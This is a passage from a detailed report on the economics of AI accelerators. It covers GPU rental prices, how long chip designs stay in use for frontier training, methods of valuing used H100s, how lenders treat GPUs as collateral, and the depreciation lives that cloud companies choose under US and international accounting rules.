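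Rents for older chips seem to fall most when there is spare capacity. Over the 30 days to early December, Nebius's spot customers paid 63% of the list price for a B300 and only 30% for an H100. A serious glut would be worse for the H100, because it would compete with newer chips that their owners had already bought. Suppose a B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s. After buying it, its owner gains from any rent above $0.36 an hour, or about $0.14 for each H100's worth of work. An H100 that costs $0.30 an hour to run would lose money at that rent.

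A slump on that scale looks distant, but it would retire older chips more permanently than a power shortage would. An H100 removed from a data center that is short of power can be moved to one with spare electricity, but if newer chips are standing idle, no data center has a reason to run it.

### How long chips stay at the frontier

Developers stop training their largest models on a chip design well before the last customer stops renting it. Epoch AI measured how long developers train frontier models on a design, which is its frontier life, by linking its databases of AI models and hardware. It left out gaming cards and found 149 frontier models trained on 14 chip designs. A model trained on more than one design counted toward each.

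Epoch AI used a seven-month cut-off to exclude designs that may still be in use. It chose seven months because, among the V100 and later designs, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design were no longer than that. The cut-off excluded two designs and left 12. The 3.9-year median and the range of 2.3 to 4.5 years come from the five remaining designs from the V100 onward.

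Epoch AI treats the newer designs separately because they belong to a different kind of industry. The newer designs trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 for the older ones. The median for all 12 designs is 2.7 years.

The cut-off is a rule of thumb, since one gap in twenty was longer than it. If someone trained another frontier model on A100s, the A100's life would extend to include the years in between. Epoch AI also couldn't identify the hardware behind 24 of 88 frontier models. It found that 15 of these wouldn't change the result whichever plausible chip they used, but the other nine could.

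A more basic limit is that one model is enough to keep a design at the frontier. If nine developers move to new chips and a tenth trains one more top-ten model on the old ones, the old design's frontier life continues, even though most of its chips are doing other work. The result also depends on which models are counted. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis with its larger set of "notable" models, the median frontier life for nine designs from the V100 onward fell to 2.1 years, and individual designs ranged from 0.3 to 6.5 years. The median fell because the larger set includes chips that few developers used.

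### From training to serving

In the usual account, chips that are no longer at the frontier move from training models to inference (running finished models for users). theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* calls this a "value cascade". In its scheme, a GPU trains large models for its first two years, answers users in real time in years three and four, and then does batch work, where nobody is waiting for the reply. The scheme is conceptual and includes no data on what chips of each age actually do. Epoch AI's median suggests that it also moves chips out of training rather early.

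The move makes technical sense because the chips in a large training run work in lockstep, while requests from users are mostly independent of each other. A company can split the requests among many small groups of chips, and an old group doesn't slow down a new one. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports that the research firm Alpine Macro thinks a larger number of chips can make up for lower quality in inference. The firm adds that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

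Four old chips need more power than the one new chip they replace, though. They are a good substitute in a half-empty data hall, but Alpine Macro's argument is weakest where power is scarce, as it is in a full hall.

Inference now sometimes uses newer chips than training does. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest models often run best on new racks such as the GB300 NVL72, while some training is cheapest on H100s. These models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parts for each token, but all the parts have to be in memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over at least two servers, and the connections between them are slower than those inside an NVL72 rack. In December 2026 Elon Musk publicly asked to rent GB300s for inference so that SpaceX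 could keep more of its own supercomputer for training.

Number formats can also limit how long a chip is worth running. The A100 has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, judges in *NVIDIA A100 in 2026* (2026) that the A100 remains competitive for smaller models with moderate inputs, but stops being the cheapest choice once a model needs that format or has to handle very long inputs.

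The cascade also needs enough undemanding work to occupy every chip that leaves training, and the industry now installs far more chips each year than it did in 2020. Musk said that rents were rising for large blocks of GPUs with fast networks, and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 where network speed matters little. Old chips would mostly end up in the market for smaller blocks. Sarı's figures are consistent with this. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median posted rent for the newest group of GPUs more than doubled, while the oldest group's fell by 40%. The mix of chips and providers in each group changed over that time, which may explain part of the fall.

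### The A100 contract that runs into 2029

In August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the design came out. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the deal to the power and cooling limits of older data centers. An air-cooled server with eight A100s draws 6.5 kilowatts, and older data centers can supply and cool roughly 20 kilowatts per rack. A GB200 or GB300 rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid piped to the chips. Those racks can't replace the A100s unless the owner rebuilds the power and cooling, so keeping the A100s doesn't take space from them.

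Each A100 uses about 0.8 kilowatts, which costs 6.5 cents an hour. Other costs add 20 cents, so under the retirement rule, the chip would be worth running at any rent above about 27 cents an hour.

But the argument compares the A100 only with Nvidia's largest racks. Nvidia also sells an air-cooled server with eight B200s that draws about 14 kilowatts, which fits in a 20-kilowatt rack. Old halls therefore protect old chips from only some of the newer ones. To compete with the B200 server, an A100 would have to earn about $0.94 an hour at the spring rents in the table, or about $2.90 at Nebius's list prices. CoreWeave has not published the rent in its A100 contract, so outsiders can't check whether it is above or below those figures.

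The nine years also overstate the hardware's age because they are counted from the A100's release. An A100 that CoreWeave installed in 2022 will be seven years old in 2029. An owner may also keep a chip running past its retirement date under the rule if they have contracted its capacity to a customer.

One contract is weak evidence about a whole fleet. It shows that at least one customer expects to want A100s in 2029, which refutes the claim that such chips are worthless after three years, but we can't tell from it how many A100s had no customer. Intrator has also said that a batch of H100s from an expired contract went straight to a new customer at 95% of the original price. But companies choose which deals to mention, and CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that only a very limited share of its capacity was coming up for renewal. These deals also took place during a shortage,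 when customers would take almost any working GPU.

Broader evidence supports this, at least for 2026. A100 rents across the market were higher in October than in January. Agrawal said that CoreWeave was largely sold out of older generations, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*. Amazon, whose fleet is much larger than the one covered by a single contract, said that it had never retired an A100 server.

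The price of a new deal can still be far from what a fleet earns on average. IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reports that the short seller Jim Chanos, who profits if CoreWeave's shares fall, put the company's revenue at $9.2 million a year per active megawatt. CoreWeave's own results give almost the same number. That is half what a megawatt of H100s would bring in at October's rent, although most of CoreWeave's chips are probably newer. Contracts signed when rents were lower, and equipment that has power but no paying customer yet, could explain much of the difference.

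## What a used chip is worth

The rent a chip can still earn also limits what anyone should pay to own it. A buyer can price one of the example fleet's H100s by looking up what similar chips sell for, by adding up its future rent, or by working out what the same computing would cost from new chips. These methods give values from $12,900 to $67,800 for the same H100 at the end of 2026.

### Three ways to price one H100

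**Resale price.** Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a working cluster entirely from second-hand parts, put the price of a used H100 without a server at $18,500 in March 2026. At that price, the roughly 8,500 chips still working in the example fleet would sell for $157 million.

The resale market might not absorb that many chips. Owners rarely move a rack once it is running, and *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the loan agreements of the neoclouds CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale don't let them sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Many published prices also don't come from completed sales. IntuitionLabs warns, for example, that the H100 price from one marketplace, Compute Exchange, combines suppliers' quotes with brokers' data.

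**Discounted rent.** A dollar of rent next year is worth less than a dollar today, so this method shrinks each year's earnings by an interest rate before adding them up:

value = sum over the remaining years of [net rent in year t ÷ (1 + interest rate)^t]

net rent = hours in a year × (hourly rent × share of hours rented − hourly running cost)

An owner who expects to sell the chip at the end also adds the sale price, discounted to the present in the same way. The table below assumes the chip will be worth nothing by then. It uses October's rent of $2.74 an hour, running costs of $0.30 and 10% interest, as in the replacement calculation for the B200.

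Two more years would take the example fleet to six years of service, and four more would take it to eight. Eight is optimistic but not absurd. Multiplayer.it quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that a cycle once thought to last four years probably lasts eight or longer, though he has a commercial interest in that claim.

One way to value a used chip is by the cost of replacing its computing power. Cao and colleagues put the price of a new B200 at $75,000, which is one-eighth of the price of a complete server. Spread over five years at 10% interest, that comes to $2.26 an hour, or $2.62 with running costs. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so matching one H100 with new B200 capacity costs $1.15 an hour. Someone who already has an H100 pays only $0.30 an hour to run it, and so saves $0.85 an hour.

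| Method | Value with two more years | Value with four more years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent stays at $2.74, chip always rented | $37,100 | $67,800 |
| Rent falls 30% a year, chip rented 80% of the time | $24,000 | $31,800 |
| Rent halves every year, chip rented 80% of the time | $20,800 | $22,500 |
| Cost of the same peak speed from new B200s | $12,900 | $23,600 |

The assumed rent matters more than the assumed lifespan, because extra years add little value unless somebody will still pay a decent rent for the chip. Two extra years add more than $30,000 if rent stays constant, but only $1,700 if it halves every year, because the chip then earns little in the third year and doesn't cover its running costs in the fourth.

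One lease offer gives a little evidence of what the market expects. In October a Chinese provider asked 84,000 yuan a month for each eight-GPU H100 server on a five-year lease, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That was only 3.4% less than a quote for a one-year lease, which suggests the provider didn't expect rents to collapse. But no customer had signed the five-year lease yet.

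Failures matter less. If 3% of chips fail each year, the values in the table's second row drop by about 3 or 4%, and 3% may be too high. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites replacement records from the Delta research system, where technicians replaced only six cards in total. That is 0.36% a year for its A100s and 0.82% for its H100s, though the H100s had been running for only 146 days.

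All of the discounted rents exceed the $18,500 resale price. One reason is that rents rose between March and October. The other is that rent also pays for the server, network, building and provider's software, none of which comes with a bare GPU. Even so, at October's rent, an owner with somewhere to run the GPU could earn back $18,500 in less than eleven months.

The ratio of price to monthly rent is very different in China. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reported a September quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server, equal to 40 months' rent at the highest local rate. This is one asking price, and SMM cautions against reading much into it. American export rules, which make these machines hard to get in China, probably explain much of the difference.

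Replacement cost depends on the work used to compare the chips. When Cao and colleagues ran Llama 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, eight B200s were only 1.9 times as fast as eight H100s. By that measure, an H100 is worth $16,800 to $30,700. But SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 rack running the much larger DeepSeek R1 model had about 17 times the throughput of the best H100 set-up. For that work, an H100 has no replacement value unless a GB300 costs more than $5.10 an hour to own and run. The method also assumes that the buyer can get new chips. When a shortage prevents that, a used chip can sell for well above its replacement cost.

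### How an H100 can rise in price and still depreciate

The price of a used chip changes over a year both because the chip gets older and because the market moves. Around 1980, the economists Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff separated these two effects when they estimated depreciation from the prices of used buildings and machines.

Depreciation is the difference in price between an older and a newer asset on the same date. Revaluation is the change in the price of assets of the same age between two dates. For a chip that goes from three years old to four:

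change in price = (price of a four-year-old chip now − price of a three-year-old chip now) + (price of a three-year-old chip now − price of a three-year-old chip a year ago)

The first bracket is depreciation and the second is revaluation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-year-old H100 sold for $18,000 last year. Today a four-year-old H100 sells for $20,000 and a three-year-old one for $24,000. The owner's chip has gained $2,000, because it lost $4,000 from aging (depreciation) and gained $6,000 from the rise in market prices (revaluation).

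Nebius raised its list prices overnight on 1 October 2026, which provides an unusually clear real example. The figures come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| Chip | Rent before 1 October | Rent from 1 October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

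No chip aged by more than a day, so the increases are entirely due to revaluation. Comparing different chips on the same list shows depreciation. On the new list, an H100 costs 47% as much as a B300, a design released less than three years later, which is a drop of about 24% for each year between them. That drop includes obsolescence, since the B300 is better as well as newer.

If that 24% held, rents in general would have to rise by about 32% a year to keep an H100's rent constant. Between January and October 2026 they rose faster than that, by 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200, so the H100's rent fell by 39% relative to the B200's.

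Asianet Newsable reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which took those increases from the price tracker Ornn, also found that rents for every model it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than a straight-line loss of value over six years would imply. The straight line accounts only for the value a chip loses with age, while rents in October 2026 also reflected a year of revaluation. A slump could reverse that revaluation without the chips ageing any faster.

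Hulten and Wykoff also multiplied each used price by the share of assets of that age that had survived, because used prices exist only for assets that somebody still wants to sell. Chips need the same correction. Valuing all 10,000 chips in the example fleet at $18,500 each would overstate the fleet's worth by about $28 million, because about 1,500 of them have died.

### What H100s have rented for

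SemiAnalysis publishes two long price series for the H100. One is a composite index that averages prices across the cloud market, with extra weight on the hyperscalers. The other gives the range covering the middle half of contract prices, which appear to be for one-year terms.

| Period | Composite index, per hour | One-year contracts, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
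| Last quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The fall in rental prices hurt those who bought late. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* (October 2024) calculated that, even with every hour rented, the buyer of a new H100 server would earn a return of barely 10% at $2.85 an hour and would lose money over five years below $1.65. A year later, the middle of the range of contract prices was $1.70.

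Contract prices then rose by almost 40% in five months, while the composite didn't move. The two measures can differ this much because hyperscalers' posted prices tend to change slowly, and most large customers don't pay them.

Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU prices, also found that H100 rents rose, from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 towards $3 by August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?*, an article on the Russian technology site ixbt. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in the spring that Ornn's H100 price had jumped 63% in a month. Ornn's price rose only 35% from January to October, so it must also have fallen for part of the year.

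The H100's implied rent was $2.95 on 28 November, up 2.1% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200's was $9.52 and the B300's was $10.85. The same month, Nvidia told investors that some customers were renewing multi-year Hopper contracts at up to twice the original rent, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

Other news from late November and early December suggests that rents were falling. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. SpaceX was also offering to rent out about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had decided not to keep, for around $5 an hour when Ornn's price was $6.53. At Nebius, spot rents for H200s averaged 20% less in the latest week than over the previous month.

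*周末鬼故事多一則？*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reports that brokers described AI companies reselling computing power they regretted renting, but that the indexes from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn stayed fairly steady. Those indexes draw mostly on neoclouds, so they could miss a change among the hyperscalers, which account for most of the demand. Going by the indexes, an H100 rented for $2.75 to $3 an hour at the start of December, with interruptible capacity available for about half that.

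Whether this lasts depends partly on what customers earn from the chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that lasting profits are unlikely any time soon because GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices collapsed. Nvidia put the fall since May at almost 60%. But a GPU-hour brings in the same revenue if it produces 2.5 times as many tokens, and better software can raise output by more than that. In SemiAnalysis's tests, three software techniques raised a B300's output about 14-fold. Phillips's more worrying point is that total spending on AI has slowed sharply, because customers aren't buying enough extra tokens to make up for the lower price.

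### V100s for $60 and B200s at 158%

Two sets of resale figures from 2026 seem to conflict. Cao and colleagues found 16-gigabyte V100s for $60 in March, down 99.4% from a launch price of $10,000, while 40-gigabyte A100s had fallen from $12,000 to $1,900. In Silicon Data's figures, released on 16 September, the B200 was at 158% of its launch price. Those figures also put A100s and H100s far above their value under straight-line depreciation over three or five years, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*.

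Much of the conflict is only apparent. In September 2026 the A100 design was more than six years old, so straight-line depreciation over three or five years had already brought its value to zero, and any price, including $1,900, is above that. The two sources nearly agree on the H100. Silicon Data found that it had lost less than half its original price, according to another ixbt article, *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (2026). Cao and colleagues' $18,500 is 54% of the H100's $34,000 release price.

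The A100 figures are further apart, at 25% of the launch price in Silicon Data's release and 16% in the paper. Different versions of the chip could easily explain the gap. Cao and colleagues priced the 80-gigabyte A100 at $5,800 in the same month that the 40-gigabyte version cost $1,900, about a third as much. The rise in rents between March and September could also have contributed.

Nvidia now sells few of its newest accelerators separately, so used B200 prices probably come mostly from whole servers. If the launch price was for a bare chip and the later one for a share of a server, the 38% premium estimated for complete H100 servers would explain much of the B200's 58% gain. Silicon Data may well have corrected for this, and a real gain is also plausible because B200 rents more than doubled during the year.

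Asking prices also differ from paid prices. Cao and colleagues fitted the Weibull curve, used earlier for chips that wear out, to eBay listings, with price in place of the surviving share. The shape parameter was 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100. Both are above 1, so they concluded that depreciation speeds up with age.

The V100 curve gives a price of about $715 for May 2024, but Cao and colleagues bought V100s that month for $215 each. Based on that price, the V100 lost about 47% of its value a year up to May 2024 and about 50% a year from then until March 2026, so the rate of loss barely increased.

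Extending the A100 curve by six months gives a fall in the 40-gigabyte version's price from about $2,000 in March 2026 to $850 in September. Silicon Data's figure of 25% would be $3,000 on the same launch price, although it may cover the larger version. Tracking one design over time can't separate depreciation from revaluation, because the chip's age and the date advance together. The weak rental market of 2025 may account for some of the apparent acceleration in the price decline.

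The V100 has also lost software support that the A100 still has. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from version 13.0 of CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on Nvidia's chips. Zeoli notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud retired its V100s the following month. Support can end suddenly, and a buyer in 2024 who expected the V100's value to decline smoothly would not have accounted for that.

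### A large language model on $960 of GPUs

In 2024, Cao and colleagues built the DumpsterCluster, a machine with 128 V100s in 16 servers and second-hand processors, memory and network cards. It cost about $32,000, roughly the price of one new H100, and they ran it for a year. By March 2026 the same parts cost $22,000, of which the GPUs made up only $7,680.

Llama 70B doesn't fit on a V100, which has 16 gigabytes of memory. The usual solution is to split each layer of the model across several GPUs, but those GPUs then have to exchange data constantly, and the V100's connections are slow. Cao and colleagues instead put whole layers on each GPU, which runs them and passes the result to the next GPU. The servers' ordinary processors move the data in the background so that the GPUs don't have to wait.

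Sixteen V100s, costing $960, produced 189 tokens a second this way. The full cluster's figure is 1,512, exactly eight times as many, which suggests that the team multiplied the smaller result. Eight H100s produced 19,885 tokens a second and eight B200s produced 37,045, so the paper overstates its result when it calls the V100 cluster's throughput competitive.

The results for a smaller model with 8 billion parameters were much better. The table compares the 128 V100s with H100s on three measures.

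| Measure | How many H100s the 128 V100s equal |
|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 16 |
| Throughput on the 8-billion-parameter model | 7.6 |
| Throughput on the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.6 |

At used prices, 7.6 H100s would cost about $141,000, or 18 times as much as the V100s. For small models, the price of a V100 has almost no relation to the work it can do. On the large model, the prices are much closer to matching the work the chips can do, since 0.6 of an H100 costs about $11,000.

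These chips are cheap despite being useful mainly because they use so much electricity. At American prices, power for a million tokens from the large model cost $0.20 on the V100s and about $0.01 on newer chips. The V100s also emitted about 41 times as much carbon per token as a B200. But Together AI was charging $0.88 per million tokens for a model of this size. At that price, the cluster running at full capacity would take in about $42,000 a year and spend $9,500 on electricity. If the price fell by 60%, in line with Nvidia's figure for tokens generally, about $7,000 a year would remain after electricity, which is too little to pay an engineer.

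Reliability was less of an obstacle. The team tested the used GPUs before installing them and kept 10% spare. Of 58 incidents during the year, 50 needed only a reset, and just one was a dead GPU.

A price near zero therefore means that power, space and skilled labour would use up most of what the chip can earn, not that the chip no longer works. An organisation with cheap electricity and its own engineers, or one that can't buy anything newer, could get far more than $60 worth of use from a $60 V100.

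### What lenders count on

If a borrower stops paying, the lender may have to sell the chips, and their resale price has moved a lot in 2026. Most lenders try not to depend on that price. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* describes banks as happy to lend against a capacity contract with a highly rated customer, even though nobody knows what the chips will be worth when the contract ends. Borrowers without such a customer pay a higher interest rate.

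A loan against a rented chip is more naturally repaid over the length of the customer's contract than over the life of the chip. A two-year contract for an H100 at $2.74 an hour is worth $37,100 today after running costs, twice what the chip alone would sell for. A bank that trusts the customer to pay can lend against the value of the contract, as long as the borrower repays before it ends.

CoreWeave's loan agreements depreciate GPUs in a straight line over six years, with no salvage value, according to Cape Fear Advisors. On that schedule, lenders would value the example fleet at $100 million at the end of 2026, compared with about $157 million at March's resale price, and at nothing by the end of 2028. The ban on selling GPU servers keeps the collateral in place so that it can earn the rent that repays the loan.

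A newer CoreWeave loan depends even more openly on a customer's contract. In November 2026 Morgan Stanley and Mitsubishi UFJ were arranging the $4.5 billion loan, which was secured by GPUs in Dalton, Georgia, and linked to a contract with Meta. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) argues that the banks are relying on Meta's credit rather than CoreWeave's, since CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yield about 18%. Nebius similarly borrowed about $775 million in July against installed GPUs and contracted customer payments.

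Providers have also passed some of the risk to their customers. Start-ups that could once reserve computing power for a year reported that providers were demanding three-year commitments, with 30 to 40% of the money up front. Two large exchange operators, ICE and CME, have announced plans for GPU futures, which would let a chip owner or a lender lock in a rental price.

The six-year schedule is cautious for the example fleet only because its owner bought the chips in early 2023, before the boom in rents. RenewEconomy forecasts that supply will catch up with demand around 2028, after which rents for older chips would fall towards their running costs, and resale prices would fall too. A B200 bought for $75,000 at the end of 2026 would still be valued at $50,000 on the lenders' schedule at the end of 2028. If the forecast is right, a lender who had to sell it then would get much less, and other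 lenders would probably be selling too because their borrowers had lost customers in the same slump.

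## What company accounts say, and the dispute over six years

The six-year straight-line depreciation schedule in CoreWeave's loan agreements is close to the one most large chip owners use in their published accounts. The number of years is a forecast, and small changes to it have a large effect on profits. In 2025 Meta added half a year to the estimated life of most of its servers, which raised that year's profit by $2.59 billion. Since November 2025 the investor Michael Burry has argued that the whole industry assumes chips last far longer than they do.

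### Choosing a life, a resale value and a method

American companies follow US accounting rules, where the standard for equipment is ASC 360. Companies in most other countries follow international rules (IFRS), where the standard is IAS 16. Under both, a company records a chip at cost and then charges that cost, less what it expects to recover at the end, to the years in which it expects to use the chip. With equal charges:

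yearly charge = (cost − residual value) ÷ accounting life

When a company first estimates the useful life of equipment, IAS 16 requires it to consider how heavily it will use the equipment, how fast the equipment will wear out and when something better will make it obsolete. *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (National Law Review, 2025) explains that two companies can choose different lives for the same chip and both comply, because their workloads, cooling and buildings differ.

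The residual value is the amount the company expects to sell the chip for at the end of its useful life. Under IAS 16, the company bases this estimate on what equipment of that age sells for today. In March 2026, the 40-gigabyte A100 was nearly six years old and sold for about 16% of its launch price. If the owner of the example fleet assumed the same percentage for its H100s after six years, the yearly charge would fall from $50 million to about $42 million.

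The annual depreciation charge depends on the chips' resale value as well as the number of years they are used. An owner who plans to sell a $300 million fleet for $100 million after four years charges ($300 million − $100 million) ÷ 4, or $50 million a year. An owner who plans to run the same fleet for six years and then scrap it charges the same amount. A company that replaces its chips quickly may therefore not be understating its costs, if it can sell the old ones for a good price.

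Equal yearly charges are a convention. According to National Law Review, US rules allow any systematic and rational method, including one that charges more in the early years. Suppose the owner of the example fleet charged a third of the remaining book value each year. The charge for 2023 would be $100 million, the same as with a three-year straight line, and about $59 million would remain at the end of 2026, compared with $100 million under a six-year straight line. Zeoli argues that six years isn't too long and that the real problem with cloud companies' accounts is the pattern of charges. He says a GPU earns most of its money early, and no hyperscaler's schedule reflects this.

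Tax deductions follow a separate timetable, so a company that changes its accounting life from six years to four pays the same tax as before. US tax law puts computers in a five-year class whatever life the company uses in its accounts, and lets companies deduct much of the cost immediately. For equipment that entered service in 2023, they could deduct 80% at once. With the ordinary first-year deduction on the rest, the owner of the example fleet could have deducted about $252 million for 2023 while charging $50 million in its accounts. Congress brought back the full immediate deduction in 2025.

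The difference between the two timetables can be large. Microsoft reported that its current US federal tax fell from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion in the year to June 2026, although its pre-tax profit rose by a third. Over the same period, its deferred federal tax went from a credit of $6.3 billion to a charge of $12.8 billion. Faster deductions for equipment and research probably explain part of this.

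### Cutting six years to four

A company that revises a life doesn't reopen its past accounts. US and international rules both treat the revision as a change of estimate, which affects only the current and future years. The company spreads what is left of the cost over the years that are left:

new yearly charge = (book value − residual value) ÷ years remaining

After two years of depreciation at $50 million a year, the example fleet has a book value of $200 million. If the owner then cuts the fleet's estimated life from six years to four, two years remain, and the charge doubles to $100 million a year. The table shows the yearly charges in millions of dollars.

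| Year | Six years throughout | Cut to four after 2024 | Four years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 2024 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 2025 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 2026 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| 2027 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Each column adds up to $300 million, so the choice of useful life only moves profit between years. An owner who assumes six years and corrects this to four after two years reports $50 million too much profit over the first two years and $50 million too little over the next two. Investors who bought shares in 2024 based on those profits don't receive corrected accounts.

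Lengthening the useful life has the opposite effect, which is larger for older equipment. Adding half a year to a five-year life cuts the depreciation charge by 9% for a new server and by 20% for a three-year-old one, which has two years left.

### When companies write chips down

When something such as a collapse in rents suggests that equipment can't earn back its book value, a company also has to test whether it can. Under US rules, the company adds up the cash it expects from using the chips and then selling them, without discounting for interest. If the total is below book value, the company writes the chips down to what a buyer would pay. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, notes that the test usually covers groups of assets rather than single chips, so a profitable group can contain many chips that would fail on their own.

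At the end of 2026, the example fleet has a book value of $100 million on the six-year schedule, with two years left and about 8,500 working chips. To earn back $100 million, each chip has to make about $0.67 an hour after running costs, which means a rent of about $0.97 an hour if customers rent it all the time. October's rent of $2.74 was almost three times that. If the rent dropped to $0.60, the chips would earn about $45 million after running costs over the two years. At 10% interest, a buyer would pay about $39 million for those earnings, so the owner would write off $61 million at once and then record about $19 million a year in depreciation.

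The US test leaves out interest, so a fleet can pass it without earning any return on the money invested. Under the stricter international rule, IAS 36, a company compares book value with the chips' sale price or their discounted future earnings, whichever is higher. At a rent of $0.97, the example fleet would just pass the US test, but its discounted earnings would be worth only $87 million. Under IAS 36, its owner would have to write off $13 million, or less if it could sell the chips for more than $87 million. An American company that has made no write-downs may therefore have book values that are too high.

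### Why US accounts ignore a price rise

At March's resale price, the example fleet's working chips were worth about $157 million, or $57 million more than their book value at the end of the year. An American owner can't add that $57 million to its accounts unless it sells the chips. It also can't reverse an earlier write-down when prices recover.

The rule favours evidence an auditor can check. An invoice shows what the company paid, but managers would have to estimate the price of 8,500 used H100s from a small market, and they benefit from a high figure. If the owner keeps the chips, the gain still reaches reported profit, because the owner collects high rents while the depreciation charge stays the same.

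Under IAS 16, companies can either keep equipment at cost or regularly revalue a whole class of it, as long as they can measure its market value reliably. An increase in value normally goes straight to shareholders' equity without counting as profit. If the owner of the example fleet revalued it to $157 million, the depreciation charge for each of the last two years would rise from $50 million to about $79 million. The owner would report higher equity but lower profits, which may be one reason few companies revalue equipment.

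### The lives that companies use

Between 2020 and 2024, the large technology companies mostly lengthened the useful lives they assumed for their servers. The table gives each company's latest change, and Amazon's last three because it reversed direction. The Amazon entries come from the filings collected in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, and CoreWeave's from 天极网's *黄仁勋认为GPU折旧周期实际更长？* (2026).

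| Company | Previous server life | New server life | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 years | 5 years | January 2022 |
| Amazon | 5 years | 6 years | January 2024 |
| Amazon | 6 years | 5 years, for some servers | January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 4 years | 6 years | July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 4 years | 6 years | January 2023 |
| CoreWeave | 5 years | 6 years | January 2023 |
| Oracle | 5 years | 6 years | Mid-2024 |
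| Meta | 5 years | 5.5 years | January 2025 |

Smaller neoclouds assume slightly shorter useful lives. Nebius went from four years to five in January 2026, and IREN uses five. Most of these figures cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so they don't show how long a company expects its H100s to last.

Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last in the same month that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the shorter life to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025 and reduced net income by $1.0 billion. In February 2025, Amazon had expected it to reduce operating income by only $0.7 billion (Usvyatsky, 2025, *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings*). Equipment bought during the year probably accounts for much of the difference.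 The extra depreciation grew from $217 million in the first quarter to $392 million in the third.

Meta confirmed in its 2025 annual report, quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, that the longer server life reduced depreciation by $2.92 billion. Meta said only that it had completed an assessment of useful lives. The change cut its total depreciation and amortisation for the year by about 14%, to $18.3 billion. The percentage is higher than the 9% reduction for a new server because Meta also owned many older ones.

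The companies' different businesses could justify their different decisions. Amazon rents its chips to customers who can leave for a competitor with newer ones, whereas Meta mostly uses its chips itself and can move an old one to easier work. The Substack writer Feeley sees the split as a sign that the industry hasn't agreed on what kind of asset these chips are. But the decisions also brought the two companies closer together, because Amazon shortened the life of some of its equipment from six years and Meta lengthened its own from five. Both now use lives of five to six years.

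In July 2026 Microsoft also lengthened the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, as quoted in *Microsoft: Cloud and AI revenue accelerating*. The change has little to do with chips, and Microsoft expected hardly any benefit to operating income in the following year. It mainly affects leases. Microsoft counts only finance leases as capital spending, and these usually cover most of a building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so fewer of Microsoft's future leases will count towards its reported capital spending.

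An extra year matters most to companies with thin profits. 天极网 cites an outside calculation that a five-year life would have added about $240 million to CoreWeave's depreciation in the second quarter of 2026, raising its operating loss from $49 million to about $290 million. Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software had cost $216 billion by June 2026. Spreading that over four years instead of six would add about $18 billion a year to its depreciation, or 11% of its pre-tax profit. This figure is rough because the total includes software and equipment that Microsoft has already written off in full.

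### Burry's $176 billion

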